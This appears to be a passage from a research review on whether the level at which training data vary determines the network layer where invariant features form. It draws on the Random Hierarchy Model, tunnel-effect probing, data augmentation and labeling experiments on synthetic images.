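Games and photographs have no agreed list of levels, so it is hard to say how much each level varies. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the researchers who write the generator choose the number of levels and how many forms each feature takes. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built such a generator, the Random Hierarchy Model, and measured how each kind of variation affects the activations in each layer of a trained network. They found that higher-level variation stops affecting the activations at later layers. The experiments suggest a mechanism for a match between level and depth, but much of the match comes from the design of the networks.

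### Classes spelled out in letters

The model imitates how complex things consist of simpler ones. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives the example of a dog, which has a head and limbs. The head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, which consist of textures and edges. Each part can take several forms without changing what the whole is.

The Random Hierarchy Model generates data by replacing a class label with a group of s features, then replacing each feature with a group of s simpler features, and so on through L levels. Each class or feature can be replaced by any of m interchangeable groups, called synonyms. The replacement rules are chosen at random from v features per level, except that no two features can share a synonym. The network receives only the bottom level and has to predict the class.

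Here is a tiny instance with two levels, groups of two, two versions of everything and three features per level:

| Symbol | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Class "dog" | PQ | RP |
| Class "cat" | QR | PP |
| Feature P | ab | ca |
| Feature Q | bc | aa |
| Feature R | cb | bb |

To make a dog, the generator might pick PQ, then spell P as "ab" and Q as "aa", which gives "abaa". Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 spellings, so there are 16 possible inputs, which a network could memorise. But with three levels and eight each of classes, features and versions, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, even though each is only eight letters long.

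### Which layer ignores which swap

To find out where a network stops distinguishing between versions, Cagnetta and colleagues swap them and measure each layer's sensitivity. The letters are level 1, so a level-1 swap respells every feature and turns "abaa" into "cabc". A level-2 swap replaces PQ with RP, which might give "cbab". All three are dogs. The sensitivity of layer k to level-l swaps is

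S(k,l) = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩,

where f_k gives the activations of layer k, x′ is x after a level-l swap, y is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets denote averages over many inputs and swaps. A value near 1 means that a swap changes the layer as much as a completely different input would, and a value near 0 again means invariance.

The main experiment used data with L = 3, s = 2 and eight classes, features and versions, and convolutional networks with four layers. Given enough training examples, invariance to level-l swaps appeared from layer l + 1 onwards:

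| Layer | Level-1 swaps | Level-2 swaps | Level-3 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sensitive | sensitive | sensitive |
| 2 | **invariant** | sensitive | sensitive |
| 3 | invariant | **invariant** | sensitive |
| 4 (output) | invariant | invariant | **invariant** |

In the tiny instance, layer 1 distinguishes "cb" from "bb", while layer 2 treats both as R. A layer that had lost all information about R would also be unaffected by swapping them, but layer 2 can't have lost it, because the later layers need it to identify the class. Cagnetta and colleagues did not check whether any single neuron or direction stands for R, so their result is about invariance, which is slightly different from a clean feature.

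### Detect, then pool

The extra layer is needed because recognising a feature with many versions takes two steps, detecting each version and then pooling them. A first-layer neuron adds the weights for the first and second letters of a pair, and outputs zero unless the total exceeds a threshold. If "c" in first place and "b" in second place each have a weight of 1, every other letter has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1, the neuron responds only to "cb". Another neuron can detect "bb". A layer 2 neuron that gives these two neurons equal weight then responds to R in either spelling. Layer 2 also receives the neighbouring pair, so it can detect a combination such as RP, which layer 3 can pool with PQ.

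One neuron usually cannot do both jobs. Its weighted sum would have to be the same for all m versions of each feature. That gives v(m − 1) equations in vs weights, which in general can be satisfied only if m is at most s + 1. The tiny instance has three equations and six weights, so a single layer could be enough. With eight features and eight versions, there are 56 equations and 16 weights, so the network needs a second layer.

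In this model, then, variation can affect depth because a feature with many versions needs a pooling step that a feature with one version does not. The input format also matters. In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the first pair alone and gave each possible pair its own input neuron. Invariance to level-1 swaps then appeared in the first hidden layer, one layer earlier than before, even though the rules and their versions were of the same kind.

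### Counting to 4,096

The network can learn that "cb" and "bb" are versions of the same feature from how often each pair occurs in each class, even though the training data doesn't mark them as such. Among the 16 inputs of the tiny instance, those that begin with "cb" or "bb" are all dogs, those that begin with "bc" or "aa" are all cats, and those that begin with "ab" or "ca" are half dogs and half cats. Versions of one feature always have the same split between classes, because the class affects which feature appears but not which pair the generator uses for it.

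Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and in doing so it performs this count. For the simplified two-layer network, Cagnetta and colleagues show that the first training step changes a neuron's weight for the pair μ by an amount proportional to

Σ_α a_α [C(μ,α)/N − C(μ)/(n_c N)].

Here N is the number of training examples, n_c the number of classes, C(μ,α) the number of examples of class α that contain the pair, C(μ) the number across all classes, and a_α the neuron's fixed influence on the score for class α. The bracket measures how far the pair's frequency in a class departs from an even spread across classes. Two versions with equal counts get equal changes, so the neuron comes to respond to them equally.

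In a small training set, the counts are noisy, and chance differences hide the real ones. Comparing the chance differences with the real ones gives the number of examples the network needs.

The signal is the real difference between pairs that spell different features. Within one class, L successive choices among m versions lead to the pair at a given position. That makes m^L routes, spread over the mv possible pairs, so each pair gets m^L/(mv) routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by roughly the square root of that average. Relative to the average, the variation is

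signal ≈ √(mv / m^L).

The noise comes from sampling. Among N training examples, about N/(n_c mv) belong to a given class and have a given pair at a given position. The relative error of such a count is

noise ≈ √(n_c mv / N).

The network can start to group the versions when the noise has fallen to the size of the signal. Setting the two equal gives

N* ≈ n_c m^L.

In the main experiment, 8³ = 512 routes are spread over 64 pairs, so each pair has eight routes and the signal is 1/√8, or about 35%. With 1,024 training examples, each combination of class and pair occurs only twice on average, and the noise is about 71%. With 8 × 512 = 4,096 examples, about 0.02% of all possible inputs, each combination occurs eight times on average, and the noise falls to about 35%, the same as the signal.

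This short derivation treats the routes as independent, but a longer calculation in the paper gives the same formula when m and n_c are large. Cagnetta and colleagues also ran experiments in which they varied the number of versions, levels and classes. The training-set size at which test error fell below a tenth of its chance level closely followed n_c m^L, as did the size at which layer 2 became invariant to level-1 swaps.

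Invariance appeared at the same training-set size for every level because the bottom level requires the most examples. Once the network has pooled the spellings at level 1, the remaining problem has one level fewer. For that problem, 8 × 64 = 512 examples would be enough, and the network already has 4,096.

This supports the existence claim in one respect, since invariant features form only when the network has seen enough of the variety in the data. The CoinRun experiments showed something similar as the number of game levels used in training rose. But the formula also gives a reason for caution about the diversity hypothesis. Doubling the versions from 8 to 16 at all three levels raises the requirement eightfold, to 32,768 examples. A network trained on 10,000 examples should therefore learn the features of the less varied data and fail on the more varied data.

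### Variation that gives no clue to the class

Cagnetta and colleagues also built data in which no group of features is more common in one class than in another. In a simple case, the rules are "dog" → PQ or QP and "cat" → PP or QQ. P is then equally common in both classes in either position, so identifying the class requires looking at both positions. Each feature still has as many versions as before.

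Networks whose layers matched the hierarchy failed on these data. Their error stayed close to that of random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two features per level. Hilton and colleagues had already conceded that a varied feature forms only if it is useful for the task. Here the features were indispensable but still did not form, because no feature on its own helped predict the class. Natural data are probably rarely so perfectly balanced, but the failure shows that variation and usefulness together do not guarantee that a feature will form.

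Depth matters too. On the ordinary, correlated data, two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs. Deep networks trained so that their features barely changed also did badly, even when their design matched the hierarchy.

### Blanks and small shifts

Parts of a real image vary in position as well as in form. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added variation in position to the model by placing each feature at random in a small window and leaving the other s₀ positions blank. Moving a feature within its window does not change the class, much as a dog is still a dog if its ear is slightly further left.

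The networks learned the task and became invariant to both shifts and synonyms at the same training-set size. Tomasini and Wyart's explanation is that a shifted spelling has the same statistical link to the class as the original, so the process that groups synonyms also groups shifted spellings with them. Layer k was insensitive to both kinds of change at levels up to k − 1.

Blanks increase the number of training examples a network needs, because many examples have nothing at a given position. With s₀ blanks per feature and L levels, the number grew by a factor of about (s₀ + 1)² for convolutional networks. For similar networks that learn separate filters for each position, the factor was (s₀ + 1)^L. With one blank per feature and four levels, convolutional networks need about 4 times as many examples and the others need 16 times as many. Tomasini and Wyart can explain the factor for networks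 with separate filters, but not yet the one for convolutional networks.

### A network shaped like the data

The network's architecture is a simpler explanation than variation for the match between levels and layers. In the main experiment, each filter covers exactly two neighbouring positions, without overlap. A neuron in layer 1 therefore receives two letters, one in layer 2 receives four, and one in layer 3 receives all eight. A feature that spans four letters cannot appear before layer 2, however much its spelling varies, and pooling its versions takes one more layer. The network also has only four layers for three levels of rules, so there is no spare layer where a concept could form instead. The limited input range of early neurons was also a rival explanation for the CoinRun result.

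Networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels would be more informative. Cagnetta and colleagues trained six-layer fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the whole previous layer, on hierarchies with fewer levels. These networks learned the task with about 2^L times as many examples, where L is the number of levels, so three levels took about eight times as many. However, the results cover only test error, so they don't show which layers became invariant.

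Tomasini and Wyart trained five standard image networks, with between 11 and 34 layers, on the sparse data and measured their sensitivity to level-1 changes at three relative depths. With enough training data, all five had low sensitivity 80% of the way through, so the invariance also forms in networks that weren't designed around the hierarchy. But the experiment gives little evidence about where each invariance forms. Three measuring points are too few to show where the level-1 invariance begins, and without results for higher levels, we can't tell whether invariance to those levels forms in later layers.

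Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the random hierarchy model layer by layer, from a number of examples that grows roughly as m^L. They train the layer nearest the input to predict the class from the first group of letters alone, so its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. In the tiny instance, "cb" and "bb" would both produce "100% dog, 0% cat", while "ab" and "ca" would both produce "50% dog, 50% cat". Synonyms therefore produce nearly the same output, and they train the next layer on these outputs in the same way.

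Ren and colleagues give three conditions that they regard as sufficient, but not necessary, for such a chain to work. The simpler parts must correlate with the final answer, the training signal that reaches them must not lead them to overfit the more complex parts, and fitting that signal must yield features that later layers can reuse. In their proof, however, they assume that level matches depth, because they assign one layer to each level in advance and train the layers separately. The proof therefore supports the location claim less than it may seem to.

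### Predicting the next symbol

Language models learn by predicting text instead of naming classes, and this changes when they learn each level of the hierarchy. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the ones before it. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, the design behind most language models, in which each position can draw on every other position. Both kinds of network learned the hierarchy one level at a time.

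The theory predicts that each further level requires m² times as many examples for a transformer but only m times as many for a convolutional network, where m is the number of versions of each feature. With six versions, those factors are 36 and 6. The measured learning curves fit this prediction. The convolutional network's advantage seems to come mainly from using the same filters at every position, since networks with local but separate filters slowed to the transformer's pace at later levels. Two architectures trained on a limited amount of text could therefore differ in which concepts they learn at all.

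The study also has a better test of whether a network holds a concept. It either replaced a hidden feature with a different one or changed only the feature's spelling. As training went on, the last layer became sensitive to replacing the feature and, after each transition, nearly invariant to changing its spelling. These measurements followed the last layer over time, so they show when a concept appears there but not which layer holds it first.

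### Moving the variation to another level

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues keep their original experiments simple by giving every level the same number of versions, so they never test whether the most varied level determines which layer holds a concept. They expect their results to carry over to unequal numbers.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, come closer. They keep m the same but make some versions much more common than others at one chosen level, following Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words make up much of any text. When that level is the bottom one and there are as many classes as features, a network needs about v m^(L−1)/f training examples to learn a version that the generator uses with probability f. For the sizes in the main experiment, that would be 1,024 examples for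 a version used half the time and 51,200 for one used 1% of the time. If all eight versions are equally common, the formula gives 4,096 again. A network could therefore treat the common versions of a concept as equivalent long before it includes the rare ones.

They then moved the unevenness from the bottom level to the top, in data with two levels and 100 versions per feature, and the learning curve stayed much the same. They measured errors, not activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether any concept changed layers.

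According to the pooling argument, going from one version of a feature to many could push a concept one layer deeper, because a feature with only one version needs no pooling. Going from 8 versions to 80 should raise the number of examples required but not change the layer. A test that none of these studies ran would compare two datasets of equal overall difficulty, one with 2, 8 and 32 versions at successive levels and the other with the order reversed. The product is 512 in both cases, the same as for 8, 8 and 8. If the location claim is right, networks with plenty of spare layers should become invariant at different depths on the two datasets.

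## How do more classes and data augmentation change the layers of image networks?

Researchers cannot control the variation in photographs as precisely as in synthetic data, but they can include more classes of object or use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Both changes help image networks keep general visual information in later layers. But adding new classes and adding crops of existing pictures affect much the same layers, which is some evidence against the claim that the level at which training data varies decides which layer holds a concept.

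### Layers that compress

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers of several designs and put a linear probe on every layer. One was VGG-19, a plain stack of 19 layers, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to about this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

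The extractor makes the classes linearly separable, and the tunnel then compresses the activations. Activations for images of the same class move closer together, and the classes move further apart. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this compression with the numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary noticeably. In VGG-19's tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes.

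This compression does little harm on the original task, but it removes information that other tasks need. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard whatever distinguishes a tabby from a Siamese. Masarczyk and colleagues looked for this loss with out-of-distribution data, which comes from a source other than the network's training set. They trained probes on networks that had learned CIFAR-10 to separate ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites older studies that also found compression, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches.

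The tunnel started later when networks were trained on 100 classes instead of ten, with the same number of images. Its start moved from layer 7 to layer 8 in VGG-19 and from layer 20 to layer 29 in ResNet-34. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so adding layers only made it longer. Both results suggest that the training data influence how many layers a network uses to build its features.

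The nine-layer shift in ResNet-34 depends heavily on the accuracy threshold, though. If the tunnel starts where the probe reaches 98% of final accuracy instead of 95%, the two starting layers become 29 and 30, a difference of one layer. The network's design also has a large effect. On the same ten classes, with the 95% threshold, the tunnel started 13 layers later in ResNet-34 than in VGG-19.

### How much survives to the last layer

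Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, asked whether every large network has a tunnel. They trained 64 networks of eight designs, including VGG and ResNet variants and vision transformers. They trained 52 of them on ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) or subsets of it, and the other 12 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They used 8,604 probes to test every layer on the network's training task and on eight other datasets, including bird species, aircraft models and flowers.

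They also changed the definition of where a tunnel starts, placing it at the layer where out-of-distribution accuracy peaks. In a 17-layer VGG variant trained on small pictures, the probe for the original task reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Their main measure of a tunnel's strength is the share of out-of-distribution accuracy that the network retains:

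r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_m is the accuracy of the probe on the best layer and a_p the accuracy of the probe on the last layer before the output. If the best layer scores 60% on bird species and the last scores 45%, the network retains 75%.

Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average across the eight datasets, which Harun and colleagues count as a strong tunnel. Another 13 retained between 80% and 90%, and eight between 90% and 95%. Only four retained 95% or more, which the researchers count as no tunnel. These proportions partly reflect the choice of networks, since many were trained on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

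### Cropping and flipping

Harun and colleagues trained each kind of network with and without augmentation, which consisted of taking random crops, resizing them to the standard size, and flipping pictures left to right. On average, augmentation raised the share retained from 64.26% to 78.41%. It also moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22 in one convolutional network, and from block 11 to block 15 in a vision transformer, where a block is the equivalent of a layer.

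A ratio like r can rise because the last layer improves or because the best layer gets worse. We can check which happened from the published figures, because dividing the last layer's accuracy by the share retained gives the best layer's accuracy. The table shows the results for the flower dataset, which has 102 kinds, using the deepest network in each family at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

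| Network | Best layer, no augmentation | Best layer, augmentation | Last layer, no augmentation | Last layer, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGm-17 | 71.8% | 77.0% | 26.0% | **64.1%** |
| ResNet-34 | 66.8% | 78.5% | 32.1% | **58.2%** |
| ViT-Tiny+ | 62.7% | 72.2% | 21.8% | **64.3%** |

Augmentation improved the best layer by 5 to 12 points and the last layer by 26 to 43. Without augmentation, these networks still developed features that distinguish flowers quite well, but lost most of that information before the output. In ResNet-18, however, the best layer gained 17 points and the last layer 19, so augmentation mostly produced better features there.

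### More classes or more pictures

Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG variant on different numbers of classes, keeping the total at 10,000 pictures. This let them separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, which was not possible in the CoinRun experiment.

| Classes | Pictures per class | Out-of-distribution accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 29.6% |
| 50 | 200 | 68.7% |
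| 100 | 100 | **79.6%** |

With the number of classes fixed at 100, the share retained stayed between 74% and 80% as the total rose from 10,000 pictures to 70,000. Adding pictures of the same classes therefore did little to weaken the tunnel, while adding classes weakened it a lot. Results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. Both have 50,000 training pictures, but the share retained was 35.8% after training on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% after training on CIFAR-100.

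Adding classes makes the pictures more varied, but it also makes the network learn more distinctions between labels. The labels alone might explain the result. If the tunnel compresses activations to about as many directions as there are classes, a probe on a ten-class network has only about ten directions for telling 102 kinds of flower apart. Harun and colleagues did not test this by keeping the pictures of all 100 classes and merging their labels into ten groups. If the network still retained about 80% in that test, the variety of the pictures would be responsible, and if it retained about 30%, the labels would be. The augmentation results do not have this problem, because crops and flips add variety without adding labels.

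The number of classes may also affect whether late layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the tunnel layers after each stage. Replacing the first-stage network's tunnel with the second-stage tunnel left accuracy on the first five classes unchanged, at about 92%. When Harun and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy at low resolution fell from 64.0% to 37.6%, so the late layers had learned something that the first task needed. The studies used different networks as well as different data, so the extra classes may not fully explain the difference.

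### Sharper pictures or less pooling

Higher resolution helped too. Networks trained on ImageNet-100 at 32 by 32 pixels retained 68.6% on average, and those trained at 224 by 224 retained 78.4%. Harun and colleagues treat resolution as a form of diversity, but the photographs are the same at both resolutions. In the VGG variants, the late layers may retain more at high resolution because their grids are larger. These networks have five pooling steps, and if each halves the width of the grid, a 32-pixel picture is reduced to a single position and a 224-pixel picture to a 7 by 7 grid.

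A pooling experiment supports this. Removing the first two pooling steps from VGG variants that receive 32-pixel images raised the share retained from 64.9% to 84.4%, a larger gain than augmentation gave on average. In the 11-layer version, this removed a tunnel that had covered layers 7 to 10, although the training data were the same. Vision transformers don't pool in this way, and in the smaller transformer, trained without augmentation, the share retained fell from 95% at 32 pixels to 64% at 224.

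From these results, Harun and colleagues propose a revised hypothesis that the number of layers before the tunnel is proportional to the diversity of the training inputs, and that the tunnel vanishes with enough diversity. The experiments cannot establish proportionality, because there is no common scale for comparing 90 extra classes with a set of random crops, and because the pooling experiment moved the start of the tunnel without changing the data. A looser version of the hypothesis, that more varied training data tend to delay or weaken the tunnel in a given network, fits the evidence well.

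### A poor match of levels

These results show that training data can change the layer where a probe works best, which is weaker than the location claim. Out-of-distribution accuracy rises with depth and then falls, and its peak moves later if the fall becomes gentler. Every feature could therefore still form in the same layer as before but last through more of the later layers. The start of a tunnel also summarises a whole dataset, such as 102 kinds of flower, so it doesn't show which layer holds any single concept.

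Both cropping and flipping images and adding classes had large effects on late layers. This also fits poorly with the simple idea that variation in the data mainly affects layers at its own level. Cropping and flipping change the position, size and orientation of what is in a picture. These are low-level properties, so under that idea crops and flips should mainly affect early layers. Only adding classes, which changes the kinds of object in the data, should mainly affect late ones.

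A defender of the match could reply that crops are not purely low-level. One crop of a dog may contain only its head and another only its hindquarters, so the network has to learn something about objects to recognize a dog from either. This argument is harder to make for flips. Harun and colleagues always applied crops and flips together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two caused the effect.

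The architecture may be the better explanation, again because each early neuron covers only a small patch of the picture. If a dog moves 50 pixels to the left, it leaves that patch, and no training can make the neuron respond as before. Only neurons that cover most of the picture can respond the same way after the move, and those are in later layers. But in the synthetic data, swapping one synonym for another changed only a small patch, so an early layer could learn to respond the same way to both. If so, how early a layer can become insensitive to a change depends on how much of the picture the change affects, and a low-level change can affect all of it.

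Comparing networks trained with and without crops could test this, by measuring how sensitive each layer is to small shifts of the image. If this is right, augmentation should make the late layers less sensitive and leave the first few almost unchanged.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, made a related measurement, using changes between training pictures and new pictures in place of crops or flips. For each group of pictures, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs, they computed

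sens_ℓ = |1 − D_ℓ(train, test) / D_ℓ(train, train)|,

where D_ℓ is the average squared distance between the activations that two sets of pictures produce at layer ℓ. A score of 0 means that new pictures lie as far from the training pictures as the training pictures lie from one another. For groups that were rare in training, the score was low in the middle layers and highest in the last layer before the output. Common groups showed less separation.

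On the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-classified group was 56.0% for a probe on the last layer and 82.0% for one on the best earlier layer, although both learned only from the original training data. Uselis and Oh suggest that the late layers may have memorised the few examples of rare groups. CoinRun agents similarly memorised their levels when there were few of them. But a rare group has fewer pictures as well as less varied ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet variants with unusual styles or difficult pictures, where the best earlier layer was more accurate than the last by about two percentage points at most.

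### A million crops of one photograph

An older experiment better fits the idea that the level at which data varies matches the layer it affects. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested whether early layers need varied photographs. They generated more than a million training pictures from a single large, crowded photograph by cropping, rescaling, rotating and recolouring it, then trained AlexNet on them without labels.

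One of their training methods, DeepCluster, sorts pictures into groups with similar activations, trains the network to predict each picture's group, and repeats both steps. They then trained linear probes on each of the five convolutional layers to predict the ImageNet class of ordinary photographs. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
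|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph, augmented | **20.7** | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 photographs, augmented | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| 1.28 million photographs | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| 1.28 million photographs with labels | 19.3 | **36.3** | **44.2** | **48.3** | **50.5** |

At layer 1, training on the single photograph gave better results than training on 1.28 million. Training on it gave 94% of the full collection's improvement over random weights at layer 2, but only 42% at layer 5. The first-layer filters also looked much like those of ordinary networks, with detectors for edges and blobs of colour, so clean low-level features can form without varied photographs.

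Image networks need some variation in their training data. In a smaller test, Asano and colleagues trained a four-layer network on identical copies of one drawing. Probes on this network were barely more accurate than probes on one with random weights, at 57.9% against 57.8% in the first layer and 47.8% against 47.3% in the fourth. Training on rescaled random crops of the drawing, with no other changes, raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points in every layer. This supports the existence claim for low-level features. One crowded picture contains edges at many angles and sizes, and augmentation exposes the network to them.

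The experiment also supports a rough match between the level at which data varies and the depth of the layer it affects. Variety within one photograph is enough for the first two layers, and variety between photographs matters increasingly in later layers. The experiment does not show that any concept changed layers. In the last layer, labels mattered more than variety. Going from one photograph to 1.28 million raised accuracy there by 9.6 points, and adding labels to the same photographs raised it by another 19.9. This gives some support to the suspicion that labels explain part of the effect of extra classes.

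### Larger models and newer tests

AlexNet is old and small, and most of Harun and colleagues' 64 networks were small too. The team also probed eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes. Six retained at least 95% of their out-of-distribution accuracy, but two versions of ResNet-50 retained 82% and 86%, so varied data do not remove the tunnel from every design.

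In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision transformers with up to 7 billion parameters, using nearly 90,000 probes on 18 datasets. Using the best of all the places they probed, instead of the usual choice of the last layer's output, removed 15.7% of the errors in the family of models trained on the least data, but only 7.6% in the family trained on the most. This is what one would expect if broader training lets general features last to the final layer. But the families also differ in design, training method and data quality, and the paper calls these findings "observational, not causal".

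They also kept the models fixed and corrupted the test pictures, for instance with blur, noise or artificial snow. As the corruption got stronger, the best layer for the probe moved earlier in the network. The best layer therefore depends on the test pictures as well as on the network and its training data.

The best place to probe depends on the position within a layer as well as the layer's depth. A transformer layer performs several operations in sequence, and Odonnat and colleagues probed the result of each. In 64.8% of the combinations of model and dataset, the best place was inside a layer, just after the nonlinear step of its feedforward part. Reading the last layer at that point recovered 42% of the possible improvement on average, while reading the final output of the best layer recovered 32%. Some information that seems lost in late layers is therefore still readable inside them,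 at a point that the usual probe misses.

The most direct test of training data in their study compared the same model before and after further training on a new dataset. When that dataset differed greatly from the original training data, the new classes were at first easiest to read from the middle layers. After the further training, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The architecture stayed the same, so the new training data had changed where the classes were easiest to read. However, variation in the data may not be the reason, because training on class labels produces this rise anyway, as Alain and Bengio noted.

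## Does it matter which attribute of the images varies?

Researchers can use artificial pictures to separate the effect of variation from the effect of the labels. They keep the variation the same and change only the labels the network is trained to predict.

Suppose a network trains on photographs of cars taken from every side. If its task is to identify the model of car, it must ignore viewpoint, so its late layers should respond alike to all viewpoints and a probe for viewpoint should do badly there. If its task is to identify the viewpoint in the same photographs, the probe should do well right up to the output.

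The diversity hypothesis doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the training data vary equally in both. Hilton and colleagues' condition that a feature must be useful for the task could explain why a viewpoint feature forms in only one of them, but not which layer would hold it. CoinRun's random levels contain both kinds of variation, since the agent has to respond to the position of a nearby buzzsaw and ignore most other things on the screen.

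### Same pictures, different labels

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of single objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained each copy of AlexNet or ResNet-50 to name only one of these attributes. Each training set contained seven values of each attribute, and the attributes were uncorrelated, so all three varied equally whichever one the network had to name.

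They then trained linear probes for all three attributes on the late layers. In AlexNet these were the last pooling step and the two fully connected layers after it, and in ResNet-50 the points just before and after the final pooling. The attribute a network had to name was easier to read than in an untrained copy, unless it was already perfectly readable there, and it stayed easy to read in every layer they tested. The other two attributes were harder to read than in the untrained copy, although the probes still did better than guessing.

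The labels determined which attributes remained easy to read near the output. The amount of variation was the same for every attribute, so it cannot explain this difference.

The results are weaker evidence of where an attribute forms. In AlexNet, the ignored attributes were most readable at the last pooling step and less so in each fully connected layer, but the untrained copy showed the same decline. The architecture alone could produce this decline, especially because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 neurons each. Training made the ignored attributes less readable but didn't change which of the probed layers they were most readable in.

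### Cars from unfamiliar angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, did the experiment with cars. They rendered five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations, and set five aside for testing. They trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on more and more of the other 20 combinations while keeping the number of pictures constant. Some networks used shared layers to name both the model and the viewpoint, while others learned only one of the two tasks.

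They scored each neuron in the last convolutional layer by how strongly it prefers one car and how little its response to that car depends on the angle:

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā), I = 1 − (max − min), Γ = √(S × I).

Here â is the neuron's average activation for its preferred car, and ā is its average for the other cars. Max and min are its highest and lowest activations for the preferred car across the viewpoints. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activations for its preferred car at the five viewpoints are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and its average for the other cars is 0.2. Then S is 0.6, I is 0.7 and Γ is about 0.65. For neurons that prefer a viewpoint, car and viewpoint swap roles.

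The score rose steadily as the training set covered more combinations, and so did accuracy on the combinations left out of training. This supports the existence claim, since the number of pictures stayed the same. The improvement also appeared in a control experiment in which Madan and colleagues added combinations in order of increasing distance from the test viewpoints, so it did not depend on adding angles ever closer to those viewpoints.

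The same variation in the images produced viewpoint neurons or removed them depending on the labels, most clearly when each task had its own network. Every neuron in the last convolutional layer was more selective for car than for viewpoint in the network trained to name cars, and the reverse was true in the network trained to name viewpoints. When the tasks shared their layers, the neurons divided about equally between the two, and the ratio depended on how much weight each task had in training.

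Madan and colleagues also built versions of ResNet-18 that split into two branches after one, two or three blocks, and accuracy on new combinations fell gradually as the tasks shared more of the network. This suggests that the conflict between ignoring and reporting an attribute is not confined to the last layers. Small separate networks outperformed shared networks with eight times as many neurons, so having more neurons did not explain the advantage of separate networks.

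It is unknown whether any feature changed layers. The scores were higher in deeper layers, but Madan and colleagues compared layers only for networks trained on 20 combinations of cars and angles, or on 30 combinations in a similar set of photographed toys. Repeating that comparison for each number of combinations would show whether specialised neurons appear in earlier or later layers as variety increases.

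### Measuring the light in order to ignore it

A network may have to work out an attribute before it can ignore that attribute. In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify the surface colour of an object floating in a room, choosing from 1,600 colours. One training set used 279 natural lights and the other used a single standard daylight, with 446,400 pictures in each. A reddish surface in white light can look like a white surface in reddish light, so the networks trained on varied light had to discount the light's colour.

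Under four new lights, the networks trained on varied light identified the exact colour with a median accuracy across colours of 80%, compared with 0% for the networks trained on one light. Flachot and colleagues then pasted objects lit by one light into a room lit by another. The networks trained on varied light now did no better than the others, so they had been using the surroundings to judge the light.

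Lighting is about as low-level as an attribute can be, because it changes the value of every pixel. If low-level variation mainly affected early layers, these networks should have learned to discount the lighting there. But Flachot and colleagues report that the networks became insensitive to it gradually across processing stages. This makes sense if discounting the light requires comparing the object with the walls, because neurons in the first layers cover too little of the picture to do that. It also complicates the trace we would expect an ignored attribute to leave. A probe for the light might become more accurate for a few layers, while the network is estimating the light, and less accurate afterwards.

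Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, compared several attributes that a network must ignore. They trained small convolutional networks on digits or photographs with 25 rotations, 25 changes of scale or 25 shifts of position. For each activation they computed

NV = variance across altered copies of one picture / variance across different pictures,

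averaged over the pictures and alterations, so that 0 means complete invariance. The average for each layer was very similar in networks that started from different random weights, but it changed with the dataset and the type of alteration.

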